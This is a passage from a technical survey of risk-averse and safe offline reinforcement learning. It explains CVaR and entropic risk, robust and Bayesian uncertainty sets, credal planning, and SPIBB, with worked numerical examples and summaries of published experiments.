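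Entropic risk avoids the choice between static and nested measures. Without discounting, applying it step by step gives the same result as applying it to the total return, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. With discounting, $\lambda$ must be multiplied by $\gamma$ at each step for the two results to match, so the best action in a state can depend on how much time has passed.

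### Dynamic programming with a budget

Static CVaR needs something extra for dynamic programming, because the state alone does not determine the best action. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that it is enough to add one number to the state, namely how much reward the agent still needs to reach its target. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, set out the procedure for a task with $H$ steps and no discounting:

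1. Treat each pair $(s, b)$ as a state, where $b$ is the remaining budget. After a reward $r$, the budget becomes $b - r$.
2. At the end of the run, set the shortfall to $V_{H+1}(s, b) = b^+$.
3. Work backwards through the steps, choosing the action with the smallest expected shortfall: $V_h(s,b) = \min_a \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s', b - r)\big]$.
4. Choose the starting budget that maximises $b - V_1(s_1, b)/\tau$, and follow the corresponding actions.

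In the gambling example, a starting budget of 10 is optimal. When the agent must choose, taking the certain 4 leaves a shortfall of 6, while gambling leaves an average shortfall of 5, so the agent gambles as planned. Without the budget, the agent would have no record of its target. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) uses a similar augmented state to maximise the probability that the return exceeds a threshold, for example that a vehicle arrives on time.

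However, the budget is continuous, so a practical algorithm has to round it to a grid. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, bounds the resulting loss at $H\eta/\tau$ per run, for returns between 0 and 1 and a grid spacing of $\eta$. With $H = 20$ steps and $\tau = 0.05$, a spacing of 0.001 allows a loss of up to 0.4. A spacing of 0.0001 reduces this to 0.04 but requires ten times as many grid points.

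### The risk-level shortcut and its error

In 2015, Chow and others proposed tracking the current risk level instead of the budget. The risk level is easier to put on a grid because it lies between 0 and 1. Their method uses the fact that CVaR is also the lowest mean an adversary can produce by multiplying the probabilities of outcomes by at most $1/\tau$. With $\tau = 0.2$, the adversary can raise policy A's failure rate from 10% to 50%, which gives a mean of 5. If the adversary multiplies the probability of a next state by $\xi$, the calculation continues from that state at level $\tau\xi$.

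Researchers built on this method for eight years before Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can fail no matter how fine the grid is. In their counterexample, the agent starts in state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability and maximises the 50% CVaR. In $s_2$ it always gets 10. In $s_1$ it chooses between a guaranteed 0 and an action that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 with probability 0.6.

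The worst half of the agent's runs return 0 on average if it takes the certain 0, and −14 if it takes the risky action. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the method of Chow and others calculates 4.

The error arises because the calculation lets the agent choose its action after seeing how the adversary has reweighted the states. In reality, the agent commits to a policy first, and the adversary's worst reweighting depends on that policy. When the adversary puts a weight of 0.6 on $s_1$, both actions give 4, and any other weight lets the agent get more, so the calculation returns 4, which no real policy achieves. Since the two actions tie, the method can return the risky one, whose true CVaR is −14.

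Hau and colleagues list several papers that relied on the method, including applied work on motion planning for automated vehicles. The budget method avoids this problem, and a risk-level method for value at risk is also correct. For CVaR, the risk-level calculation gives the right value for any fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the risk level.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) trace errors in the calculated CVaR to policies that depend on the risk level. For such a policy, the calculated value is never below the true CVaR but can be above it. They also construct a problem where no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting risk level, and recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

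### Policy gradients

Budget tables are impractical when the state consists of dozens of sensor readings. Policy gradient methods avoid them by adjusting the parameters $\theta$ of a policy directly. To increase the mean return, the algorithm runs the policy many times and makes the actions from high-return runs more likely. For CVaR, it collects $N$ runs with returns $X_1, \dots, X_N$, finds their $\tau$-quantile $\hat{b}$, and estimates the gradient as

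$$-\frac{1}{\tau N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{b} - X_i)^+ \sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

A small step in this direction makes the actions in the worst runs less likely, in proportion to how far each run fell below the quantile. The algorithm then collects new runs and repeats. In general, this finds only a local optimum. It also needs runs of every new policy, which an offline learner can get only from an estimated model.

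Runs above the quantile contribute nothing to the gradient. With 100 runs and $\tau = 0.05$, the algorithm discards about 95 of them, including all the successful ones. Suppose that early in training, 90% of runs through a maze fail with a return of 0 and 10% reach the goal. The worst 5% of runs all return 0 and the quantile is also 0, so the gradient is zero and the algorithm learns nothing from the runs that reached the goal.

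Greenberg, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor call this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their method first averages over most of the runs, then gradually narrows the average to the intended tail. It also samples difficult conditions more often, so that the tail contains more runs. They report improvements in maze, driving and resource-allocation tasks, including cases where the standard method fails completely.

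Because CVaR ignores the upper part of the return distribution, several policies can also tie for the best CVaR in the same problem. Rigter shows this and gives an algorithm that picks the tied policy with the highest mean return.

Entropic risk uses every run, but weights it by $e^{-\lambda X}$, which can overflow or underflow. With $\lambda = 1$, a return of −100 gives a weight too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, while a return of 200 gives one that rounds to zero. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, observed both problems when they trained a network to estimate exponentiated returns in CartPole, a simple balancing task. Risk-averse settings gave values and gradients close to zero, while risk-seeking settings made them explode.

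A stabilised version of the approach has the network output the logarithm of the exponentiated value, then rescales and clips the gradient. In CartPole, this version learned an optimal policy for all four risk settings, while the original did so for only one.

Granados and Pacheco then tested a full actor-critic algorithm, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their values, on three simulated robots. Certain regions added zero-mean random noise to the reward. This noise does not change the mean return, but if it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, each step in these regions lowers entropic risk by $50\lambda$. The algorithm learned to avoid them and outperformed an earlier exponential method on all three robots. It did better than a mean-variance method on the most complex robot and about equally well overall. Granados and Pacheco caution that the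 updates may still be unstable in some settings, and that users must tune the risk parameter for each task. Their agents learned by interaction, so the experiments did not test how the algorithm would perform on a fixed dataset.

### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning, which Bellemare and others introduced in 2017, estimates the distribution of returns for each state and action. A common version stores the distribution as, say, 50 quantiles. For each recorded transition, the algorithm takes the 50 quantiles for the next state and the action that the policy would choose there, multiplies them by $\gamma$ and adds the observed reward. It then moves the quantiles for the current state and action towards the result. To calculate the 10% CVaR, it averages the lowest five quantiles.

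The same learned return distribution gives the mean, value at risk, CVaR or any spectral risk measure, and the method can learn from recorded transitions. This makes the method convenient for offline algorithms that use neural networks.

But even with a distribution for each state, the plan that is best at the start can conflict with the action that is best later. An agent that picks the action with the best CVaR in every state it reaches takes the certain 4 in the gambling example and gives up the plan with the best static CVaR. To optimise the static measure, the algorithm still needs the remaining budget as part of the state.

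### Why tails need more data

An estimate of the 5% CVaR depends on about 5% of the runs, or about 50 in a dataset of 1,000. A small difference in the failure rate can also change the CVaR substantially. Suppose a run returns 0 if it fails and 1 otherwise. The 5% CVaR is 0 if 5% of runs fail and 0.2 if 4% fail, although the mean return differs by only 0.01. It takes about 1,900 runs for that one-point difference in the failure rate to equal two standard errors. For a mean return near 0.5, a difference of 0.2 equals two standard errors with only 25 runs.

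Wang and colleagues use a pair of distributions like this to prove a lower bound for agents that learn by interaction. They measure regret, which is the sum over $K$ runs of the gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy used. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, and returns between 0 and 1, any algorithm has an expected regret on the order of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{SAK}{\tau}}$$

on some problem. To bring the average regret per run down to a given level, an agent that targets the 5% CVaR therefore needs about 20 times as many runs as one that targets the mean.

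Their own algorithm has regret of at most about $\sqrt{SAK}/\tau$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which would mean 400 times as many runs instead of 20 times. They close this gap only for returns with a continuous distribution whose density stays above some minimum. Real returns often violate this condition, for example when the only outcomes are success and failure. A later paper by Wang and others extended the approach to optimized certainty equivalents, but kept a similar condition for its sharpest CVaR result.

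Chen's preprint removes the condition without changing the algorithm. The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed its mean. At the budget the algorithm selects, the mean shortfall is at most $\tau$ plus an estimation error, which bounds the variance whatever the shape of the distribution. The improvement matters mainly for very large $K$, since the remaining terms in the bound still grow as $1/\tau$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Chen's conditions for the main term to dominate require about ten billion runs in a problem with 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and $\tau = 0.05$.

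Nested CVaR can require even more data. The regret bound of Du and colleagues includes a factor that can reach $1/\sqrt{\tau^{H-1}}$, which is about 23 for $\tau = 0.5$ and ten steps. The factor is smaller if the policy has a reasonable chance of visiting every reachable state. All these results assume that the agent can collect more data where it needs them, whereas an offline learner has only the failures in its log.

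### Risk aversion in a wrong model

A risk measure evaluates the distribution it is given. If the log of the toy server room contains no overheating, the estimated model gives a reward of 1 at every step with certainty, so the mean, the entropic risk and the CVaR at every level are all 10. Making the agent more risk-averse would then not make it more careful. In the adversarial description of CVaR, the adversary can multiply a probability by up to $1/\tau$, which leaves some margin if the model underestimates the probability of a danger that appears in the log, but an estimated probability of zero stays zero.

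Risk aversion can even make the agent more confident in a mistake. In the earlier example with ten alternatives, the baseline succeeds 60% of the time, and an alternative that succeeded in both of its trials has an estimated success rate of 100%. The alternative's estimated mean is 0.4 higher than the baseline's. Its estimated 20% CVaR is 1 higher, because the worst 20% of the baseline's runs are all failures. The alternative actually succeeds only half the time, and its true CVaR is 0, the same as the baseline's. Rigter's method for breaking ties in CVaR likewise assumes that the agent knows the environment exactly. A risk measure can account for doubt about the model only if the distribution of returns includes that doubt.

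## Treating the model as uncertain

A planner that uses only the estimated model trusts it as much after ten records as after ten thousand. Robust planning replaces the single model with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, which contains every model that is still plausible given the data, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance:

$$\max_\pi \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} \rho(\pi, M)$$

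Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) published the basic theory of robust Markov decision processes, in which a policy is judged by its worst-case performance over a set of possible environments. If the set contains the true environment, the policy's true performance cannot be below that worst case. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how likely the set is to contain the true environment.

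### The uncertainty set

A common type of set limits how far the transition probabilities for each state and action can be from the estimate:

$$\sum_{s'} \big| T(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a) \big| \le e(s,a)$$

The sum on the left is the L1 distance. It is never above 2, and moving a probability of $m$ from one next state to another changes it by $2m$. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give a radius for which the set contains all the true transition probabilities with probability at least $1-\delta$:

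$$e(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)} \ln \frac{|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Halving the radius takes four times as many records. The radius also grows with the number of states. In a problem the size of the mail-order catalogue example, with 64 states and two actions, a radius of 0.1 at $\delta = 0.05$ requires about 10,400 records of each action in each state.

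To find the best worst-case policy, the planner uses a robust version of the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{T \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} T(s')\, V(s') \Big]$$

With an L1 set, the minimum is easy to calculate. The adversary moves up to $e(s,a)/2$ of probability to the next state with the lowest value, taking it from the highest-value states first.

Suppose the log of the toy server room contains ten transitions from the cool state and no overheating. The estimated model values the cool state at 10 and the hot state at 9. With two states, one action in each and $\delta = 0.05$, the radius is 1.01, so the adversary can raise the probability of overheating from 0 to 0.50. One backup of the cool state gives

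$$1 + 0.9\,(0.50 \times 10 + 0.50 \times 9) \approx 9.55$$

If the hot state's behaviour is known, repeating the backup until the values stop changing gives a final value of 6.88. With ten thousand transitions and no overheating, the radius is 0.03 and the final value is 9.86. The estimated model gives 10 in both cases.

Robust planning also avoids the mistake in the earlier example with ten alternatives, where the learner gave up a baseline that succeeds 60% of the time. After two trials, the radius is above 2, so every alternative has a worst-case success rate of 0. The learner therefore keeps the baseline. With 11 actions and two possible outcomes, an alternative that never fails needs 22 trials before its worst case beats the baseline.

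The state-by-state calculation works because the set is rectangular, meaning that the limits for one state-action pair don't depend on the probabilities chosen for any other. The adversary can therefore choose the worst probabilities for each pair separately, and the results still form a model in the set. Petrik and colleagues cite a proof that robust planning with rectangular L1 sets takes polynomial time. However, rectangular sets make the planner more cautious, since they allow every estimate to be wrong in the most harmful direction at once. Suppose a single unknown, such as the outdoor humidity, affects ten states. Humid air might be bad for some of them and good for others, so separate worst cases could combine humid air in some states with dry air in others, which is impossible when all ten share the same humidity.

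### Percentiles and tails of a posterior

An uncertainty set does not distinguish between its more and less likely members. A Bayesian learner has a posterior, which assigns each model a probability given the data and a prior. Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion, from 2010, uses the posterior to choose the policy with the highest performance level $y$ that satisfies

$$P\big(\rho(\pi, M) \ge y \mid \mathcal{D}\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

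This is value at risk applied to models instead of runs. A learner can also apply CVaR to the posterior, for example by averaging a policy's performance over the worst 5% of models.

An alternative that succeeded in both of its trials has an estimated success rate of 75%, as before, if the prior treats all success rates as equally likely. But there is a 5% chance that the true rate is below 37%, and the average rate over the worst 5% of models is 28%. A learner that uses either of these lower figures keeps the baseline.

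These Bayesian criteria need less evidence than the L1 set. An alternative with a perfect record beats the baseline after five trials under the 5% percentile criterion, after seven under the 5% CVaR, and after 22 under the robust criterion. Part of the reason is that the L1 guarantee holds for all 11 actions at once and needs no prior. The reliability of the Bayesian criteria depends on their prior. If all ten alternatives have a true success rate of 50%, at least one has a perfect record after five trials each in 27% of datasets, and the percentile criterion then selects a worse action than the baseline.

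### CVaR as a worst case over models

Risk aversion within a single model is also a form of robustness. CVaR is the lowest mean return that an adversary can cause by multiplying the probability of each run by at most $1/\tau$. A run's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so the adversary can do this by changing individual transition probabilities, as long as the factors along any run multiply to at most $1/\tau$. Chow and others used this in 2015 to show that maximising CVaR in a model is the same as maximising the worst-case mean return when the model's transition probabilities may be wrong by a limited amount.

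For $\tau = 0.05$, the product of the factors is at most 20, so the adversary can make one rare transition 20 times as likely, or two transitions in the same run about 4.5 times as likely each. A rectangular set is harsher in this respect, because the adversary can use the full radius at every step.

But the limit of 20 stays fixed as data accumulate, whereas the L1 radius shrinks. Unlike the CVaR adversary, the L1 adversary can also make an event possible when its estimated probability is zero. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) note in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* that if the estimate is wrong, the true distribution may lie outside the set that CVaR protects against. They conclude that a cautious agent needs a separate set of plausible models, with its own parameter.

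### Comparing two policies in the same model

Rigter points out that robust planning can be too conservative, because it may give up performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a very unlikely worst case. It can also reject a policy that is better than the baseline in every plausible model. Petrik and colleagues illustrate this with two plausible models:

| | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 |
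|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The two policies differ only in the first state, whose behaviour is known. The new policy's reward there is higher by 1. Both policies then take the same action in a poorly understood state, where the reward is either 10 or −10.

A standard safety test accepts a new policy only if its worst-case return is above the baseline's best-case return. Here, the new policy's worst-case return is −9 and the baseline's best-case return is 10, so the test rejects the new policy. The test evaluates the two policies in different models, although only one model can be true. If the uncertainty set is large enough, even the baseline fails when compared with itself.

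Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies within each model and maximise the smallest difference, which they call minimising robust baseline regret:

$$\max_\pi \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} \big[ \rho(\pi, M) - \rho(\pi_b, M) \big]$$

In the example, the new policy is better by 1 in both models, so the learner adopts it. The baseline always scores 0 on this objective, so the optimal policy scores at least 0. If the set contains the true environment, the chosen policy performs at least as well as the baseline, which meets the safe-improvement criterion with $\zeta = 0$.

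Sometimes the best policy chooses actions at random, which is never necessary when maximising the mean return in a known MDP. Suppose the baseline returns 2 in one model and 1 in the other. Action $a_1$ returns 3 and 1, so it improves on the baseline only in the first model. Action $a_2$ returns 2 in both, so it improves only in the second. Choosing each action half the time gives an expected improvement of 0.5 in either model, while no deterministic policy guarantees any improvement.

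Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, even with a rectangular set. Finding the worst model for a given new policy is already NP-hard, because the adversary must choose a single model for both the new policy and the baseline. Making a bad state more likely hurts the new policy, but it also hurts the baseline if the baseline visits that state. Whether the change increases the gap between them can depend on the model's probabilities in other states, so the adversary cannot handle each state separately.

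Their practical algorithm treats the transitions under the baseline's actions as exactly known by setting $e(s,a) = 0$ for those actions. The baseline's performance is then the same in every plausible model, and ordinary robust planning solves the problem in polynomial time. This assumption is reasonable when the baseline produced most of the data. Errors in transitions that the two policies share also tend to affect both returns similarly, as in the example above. However, the safety proof requires the set of plausible models to contain the true environment, so it does not cover the practical algorithm if the baseline's transition estimates are wrong.

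Petrik and colleagues also tested the algorithm on buying and selling energy with a battery. The battery's physics are well understood, so the learner only had to estimate how energy prices move between 10 levels, rather than the transitions for 1,000 state-action pairs, which greatly reduced the data it needed. The algorithm did best in most cases, although the results are averages over only five runs.

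### Planning for both kinds of uncertainty

Robust planning normally uses the mean return within each model, so it ignores aleatoric uncertainty. Rigter considers this natural when a policy will run many times, because good and bad luck average out. An error in the model does not. For a single use, the earlier alternative that succeeded in both trials has a 75% chance of success under the uniform prior, and it doesn't matter whether a failure would come from bad luck or a poor action. But over a thousand uses, there is a 5% chance that fewer than about 370 succeed.

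Rigter addresses both kinds of uncertainty by maximising the CVaR of the return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. In this type of MDP, the state includes the agent's beliefs about the environment, which it updates after every step. The distribution of returns therefore covers both bad luck and the possibility that the environment is a bad one. The agent can also plan for what it will learn during the run.

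For example, suppose a task has ten steps and the old machine setting always earns 0. A new setting either gains 1 at every step or loses 1 at every step, and the two cases are equally likely. A robust planner keeps the old setting, because the new one could lose. An agent that can update its beliefs could try the new setting once and switch back if it loses, for a total return of either 10 or −1. The average over the worst 80% of outcomes is 3.1, so an agent that maximises the 80% CVaR tries the new setting. An agent that maximises the 50% CVaR does not, since the worst half of outcomes return −1.

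Finding such a plan takes a lot of computation, because the agent must consider every belief it might form. Rigter's algorithm approximates the solution by combining Bayesian optimisation with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures and explores the promising ones further. It applies to problems with few states and actions, and needs a suitable prior over environments.

For larger offline problems, Rigter's *One Risk to Rule Them All* trains an ensemble of neural networks on the dataset, each of which predicts a distribution over next states. In simulated runs, the algorithm samples candidate next states from across the ensemble and gives extra weight to those with low values. The candidates vary both because the environment is random and because the networks disagree where there is little data. A risk-averse agent therefore avoids areas that the data covers poorly, where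 it might otherwise exploit errors in the model.

This combines the two kinds of uncertainty without distinguishing between them. Suppose that in one state, all five networks correctly predict a 20% chance of a next state worth 0 and an 80% chance of one worth 10. In another state, four networks predict with certainty a next state worth 10, and the fifth predicts with certainty one worth 0. The combined distribution is the same in both cases, so the 40% CVaR is 5 in both. Treating the two states alike may be appropriate for a single decision, but more data could resolve the disagreement in the second state and would not change the known risk in the first.

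### A driving test with a poorly observed hazard

Löhr and colleagues tested what happens when a risk-averse planner does not account for errors in its model. In their simulation, a car has to reach a goal on a small grid. The direct route takes 8 steps but crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives on it end in a crash. A safe detour takes 26 steps. Each step costs 1, a crash costs 8 and ends the drive, and reaching the goal earns 40. The direct route has a mean return of 20.4, compared with 14 for the detour.

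The planner received 1,000 records of each ordinary cell, none with a crash, but only 1 to 50 records of each hazard cell. Löhr and colleagues compared three agents:

- One maximised the mean return under the estimated crash probabilities.
- One maximised the 10% CVaR under the same estimates.
- One optimised the 10% CVaR against the worst crash probabilities in a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions.

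The credal set contains every crash probability that makes the records at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting probability does. After one visit without a crash, the set includes probabilities up to 85%. The upper limit falls to 21% after eight such visits and to 9% after 20.

Each agent planned from 150 random datasets and drove each planned route 1,000 times. The mean-return agent crashed in about 27% of drives. The CVaR agent without a credal set also drove into the hazard when it had few records of the hazard, because the estimated crash probability is zero until a crash appears in the data. Eight visits to a hazard cell have a 43% chance of producing no crashes. The credal agent never crashed, whatever the number of records.

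The results were similar on a larger map, where the shortcut crossed 12 hazard cells and had a 13.5% chance of a crash. The CVaR agent without a credal set took the shortcut with up to 67 records per hazard cell. With 90 records, it still did so in 73% of the datasets, and it became safe only with 167 records. The credal agent took the detour every time.

The hazard was real in every dataset, so the experiment does not measure what the credal agent would lose if the shortcut were safe. On the small map, even after 50 visits to each hazard cell without a crash, the credal set would still allow about an 11% chance of crashing on the direct route. The agent would therefore keep taking the detour and earn 18 fewer points of reward per drive. The detour was acceptable only because the data included many records of the ordinary cells. With fewer records, its worst-case crash probability would rise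 too.

In a simulated hospital triage task from the same paper, sending a patient with sepsis home has a cost of 20, while unnecessary intensive care has a cost of 4 to 8. The training data included only about 6 of the 120 septic patients with an unusual presentation. Compared with a model that minimises the mean cost, the credal method reduced the CVaR of the cost from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the mean cost from 1.63 to 1.97. A CVaR rule without the credal set also reduced the worst costs, but it sent nearly every patient to intensive care, at about three times the mean cost. With 30 of the unusual cases in the training data, the CVaR was 7.4 for the mean-cost model and 6.5 for the credal method, so the benefit of caution was much smaller.

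### Sets of plausible values

A learner can use a set of plausible $Q$-values instead of a set of models. The existing algorithm SAC-N trains $N$ networks to estimate $Q$-values and uses the lowest estimate for each action. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to robust planning with a box-shaped set, in which each action's value can vary independently of the others.

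The box can be too pessimistic for the same reason as the standard safety test for policies. Suppose one network estimates the values of two actions as 10 and 2, and another estimates them as 2 and 10. A policy that chooses each action half the time is worth 6 under either network. The box uses the lowest estimate for each action, which is 2 in both cases, so it gives the policy a value of 2.

Chenreddy and Delage's epistemic robust actor-critic replaces the box with sets that preserve the relationship between the actions' values. One version uses the convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of the networks' estimates and gives 6 in this example. Another fits an ellipsoid to the estimates, using their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The value of a policy with action probabilities $\pi$ is then

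$$\pi^\top \mu - \kappa \sqrt{\pi^\top \Sigma\, \pi}$$

where $\kappa$ determines the size of the ellipsoid. In the tabular tests, an ellipsoid that covers 90% of the networks did better on the smallest datasets than one that covers them all, probably because it ignores outliers. To reduce the computing cost, a further version gets the mean and covariance from a single network.

The experiments also varied how cautious the behaviour policy was. In a machine-replacement task with ten levels of wear, the most cautious policy replaced the machine from level 6 onwards, while the least cautious waited until level 9. Even long logs from the most cautious policy therefore contained few records of badly worn machines. The behaviour policies also took a random action 10% of the time.

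The table gives mean scores on the smallest datasets, averaged over three behaviour policies. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy, and 100 corresponds to the optimal policy in the machine-replacement task and to a risk-neutral reference policy in the other two tasks.

| Task | Transitions | SAC-N (box) | Convex hull | Ellipsoid (90%) | Behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 100 | 84 | 86 | 90 | 93 |
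| CartPole | 1,000 | 76 | 74 | 79 | 90 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 69 | 74 | 97 | 89 |

The ellipsoid did best in all three tasks, by a wide margin in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. With 100 times as much data, the three methods were within six points of each other in every task, so the shape of the set matters most when data are scarce.

On the smallest machine-replacement and CartPole datasets, every version of the algorithm scored below the baseline policy that had produced the data. The algorithm uses pessimistic values to choose between actions, but it never checks whether the resulting policy is better than the baseline.

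## Keeping the baseline policy where data are thin

In 2019, Laroche and colleagues proposed safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), in which the new policy copies the baseline wherever the data are thin and departs from it only where there are enough records. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not the bootstrapping in a Bellman backup.

### How SPIBB works

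The learner needs the dataset, the baseline's action probabilities and a count threshold, $N_\wedge$. It then takes these steps:

1. Count how often each action appears in each state, and build the estimated model $\hat{M}$ from the same records.
2. Mark every state-action pair with fewer than $N_\wedge$ records as uncertain.
3. Give each uncertain action the same probability as the baseline does.
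4. In each state, add up the baseline's probabilities for the other actions, and give the whole sum to whichever of them has the highest estimated value.
5. Recalculate the values of the new policy in $\hat{M}$, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

This is policy iteration with one restriction, and it takes hardly any longer to run. If every action in a state has enough records, the learner chooses freely, as Basic RL does. If fewer than two actions have enough records, it keeps the baseline policy in that state.

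Suppose a state has four actions and $N_\wedge = 10$, so that actions 3 and 4 are uncertain:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Estimated value of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of records | 50 | 30 | 4 | 1 | |
| Estimated value | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.0 | |
| Baseline policy | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.16 |
| Basic RL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Strict SPIBB | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.24 |
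| Relaxed SPIBB | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.38 |

Basic RL always takes action 4, based on a single record. The strict version of SPIBB keeps the baseline probabilities of actions 3 and 4 and assigns the remaining probability of 0.7 to action 2.

The relaxed version may lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. It assigns probability to the actions in order of estimated value, highest first. Action 4 comes first and gets its maximum of 0.1. Action 2 comes next and has enough records, so it gets the remaining 0.9.

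SPIBB also limits how far an error spreads to earlier states. A Q-learning backup through this state would use the highest value, 3.0. SPIBB replaces that maximum with

$$\sum_{a' \text{ uncertain}} \pi_b(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a') \;+\; \Big(\sum_{a' \text{ known}} \pi_b(a' \mid s')\Big) \max_{a' \text{ known}} Q(s',a')$$

which equals $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.0 + 0.7 \times 1.2 = 1.24$. The lucky record still raises the result, but only with a weight of 0.1.

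Laroche and colleagues prove that the strict version meets the safe-improvement criterion if $N_\wedge$ is large enough. After a well-recorded action, the agent may take several uncertain ones with the baseline's probabilities. The proof treats this stretch as one long step. Because the baseline produced the data, the records contain samples of such stretches, and the learner doesn't need to estimate the effect of each uncertain action separately.

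The relaxed version has no such proof. Suppose the four records of action 3 were low by chance and its true value is 2.0, while the estimates for actions 1 and 2 are correct. Moving 0.2 from action 3 to action 2 then loses 0.16, and moving 0.4 from action 1 to action 2 gains 0.08. The relaxed policy ends up 0.08 below the baseline, and the strict one 0.08 above it.

### Tests on a small grid

The first test used a five-by-five grid with four actions. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the opposite corner. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.75, in the opposite direction with probability 0.05, and to each side with probability 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the baseline's performance is 0.4 and the best policy's is 0.6, which correspond to roughly 18 and 10 steps to the goal.

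Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment 100,000 times. Each time, they ran the baseline to generate new datasets of 10 to 10,000 runs, trained a policy with each algorithm, and measured the policy's true performance. They report the mean and the 1%-CVaR, which is the average performance of the worst 1,000 policies for each dataset size. They compute this CVaR over datasets rather than runs, so the worst 1% are the policies trained on the unluckiest datasets.

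Basic RL beat the baseline on average but fell well short of the optimum, and its average did not rise steadily with more data. Its worst policies were disastrous, sometimes even with very large datasets. Those datasets still contained some state-action pairs only once or twice, and Basic RL built its plan around the pairs whose few samples happened to have good outcomes.

Both versions of SPIBB did well on average. The relaxed version stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of cases. The strict version did slightly worse and fell a little below the baseline when the datasets had only ten runs and the threshold was low.

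A robust planner did even worse than Basic RL. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, and ignored the goal. (The planner's safety test rejected the new policy every time, so the researchers reported results without the test.)

The version without a proof was still the safer one because it removes actions with few records. When a reasonable baseline produces the data, these are usually actions that the baseline avoids for good reason, so removing them is more likely to help than to hurt.

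A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers kept the same baseline but collected the data by choosing actions uniformly at random, so a low count no longer suggested a poor action. The strict version then did slightly better than the relaxed one. Neither version was completely safe with 20 or fewer runs and a threshold of 10 or less. Basic RL became safe with 100 runs, since random data cover all the actions.

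### Good and bad baselines

The next experiments used randomly generated problems with 50 states (an appendix says 25) and four actions. Each action leads to one of four possible next states, and the only reward is for reaching the state that is hardest to reach. For every problem, the researchers generated baselines of different quality, from 10% to 90% of the way between a uniformly random policy and the optimal one.

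With the 90% baseline, only the two SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of cases, where "safe" allows for a small loss. On a scale where the baseline scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 1, the researchers still count −0.5 as a good result, because a baseline this strong is already close to optimal. A score of −0.5 is a loss of only 5% of the distance between the random and the optimal policy.

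With the 10% baseline, SPIBB did worse than basic RL and a method that penalises rarely recorded actions, which had the best averages and were also the safest. SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets, although it caught up on larger ones. Copying the baseline where data are thin is a poor choice when the baseline is little better than random. A user who knows that the current policy is bad therefore has less reason to use SPIBB, and being no worse than that policy is also a weak form of safety.

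### Helicopter navigation

For problems with continuous states, Laroche and colleagues replaced the counts with pseudo-counts. Each recorded transition with the same action adds $\max(0, 1 - d)$ to the pseudo-count of a given state and action, where $d$ is the distance between the recorded state and the given one. A transition at a distance of 0.3 adds 0.7, and one at a distance of 1 or more adds nothing.

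The test used a simulated helicopter that flies across a square towards a target corner. The state gives its position and velocity in two dimensions, and the nine actions combine backward, zero or forward thrust in each dimension. Random noise disturbs both position and velocity. If the helicopter goes too fast, the flight ends with a reward of −1. Otherwise, the flight ends when the helicopter leaves the square, with a reward between −1 and 10 that depends on how close it is to the corner. The baseline was a partly trained neural network with some randomness added to its choices.

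They compared SPIBB with DQN, the standard version of Q-learning with a neural network. For each setting, they generated 20 datasets and trained 15 networks on each. DQN performed worse than the baseline on average, and the worst 10% of its 300 policies got the lowest possible score. SPIBB improved on the baseline's mean with any threshold of 1 or more, and on its 10%-CVaR with a threshold of 8 or more. The guarantee for finite problems does not extend to these networks. The distance-based count makes sense here mainly because nearby positions and velocities behave alike. It would be much harder to define a useful distance between two patients.

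### Restricting the policy or penalising values

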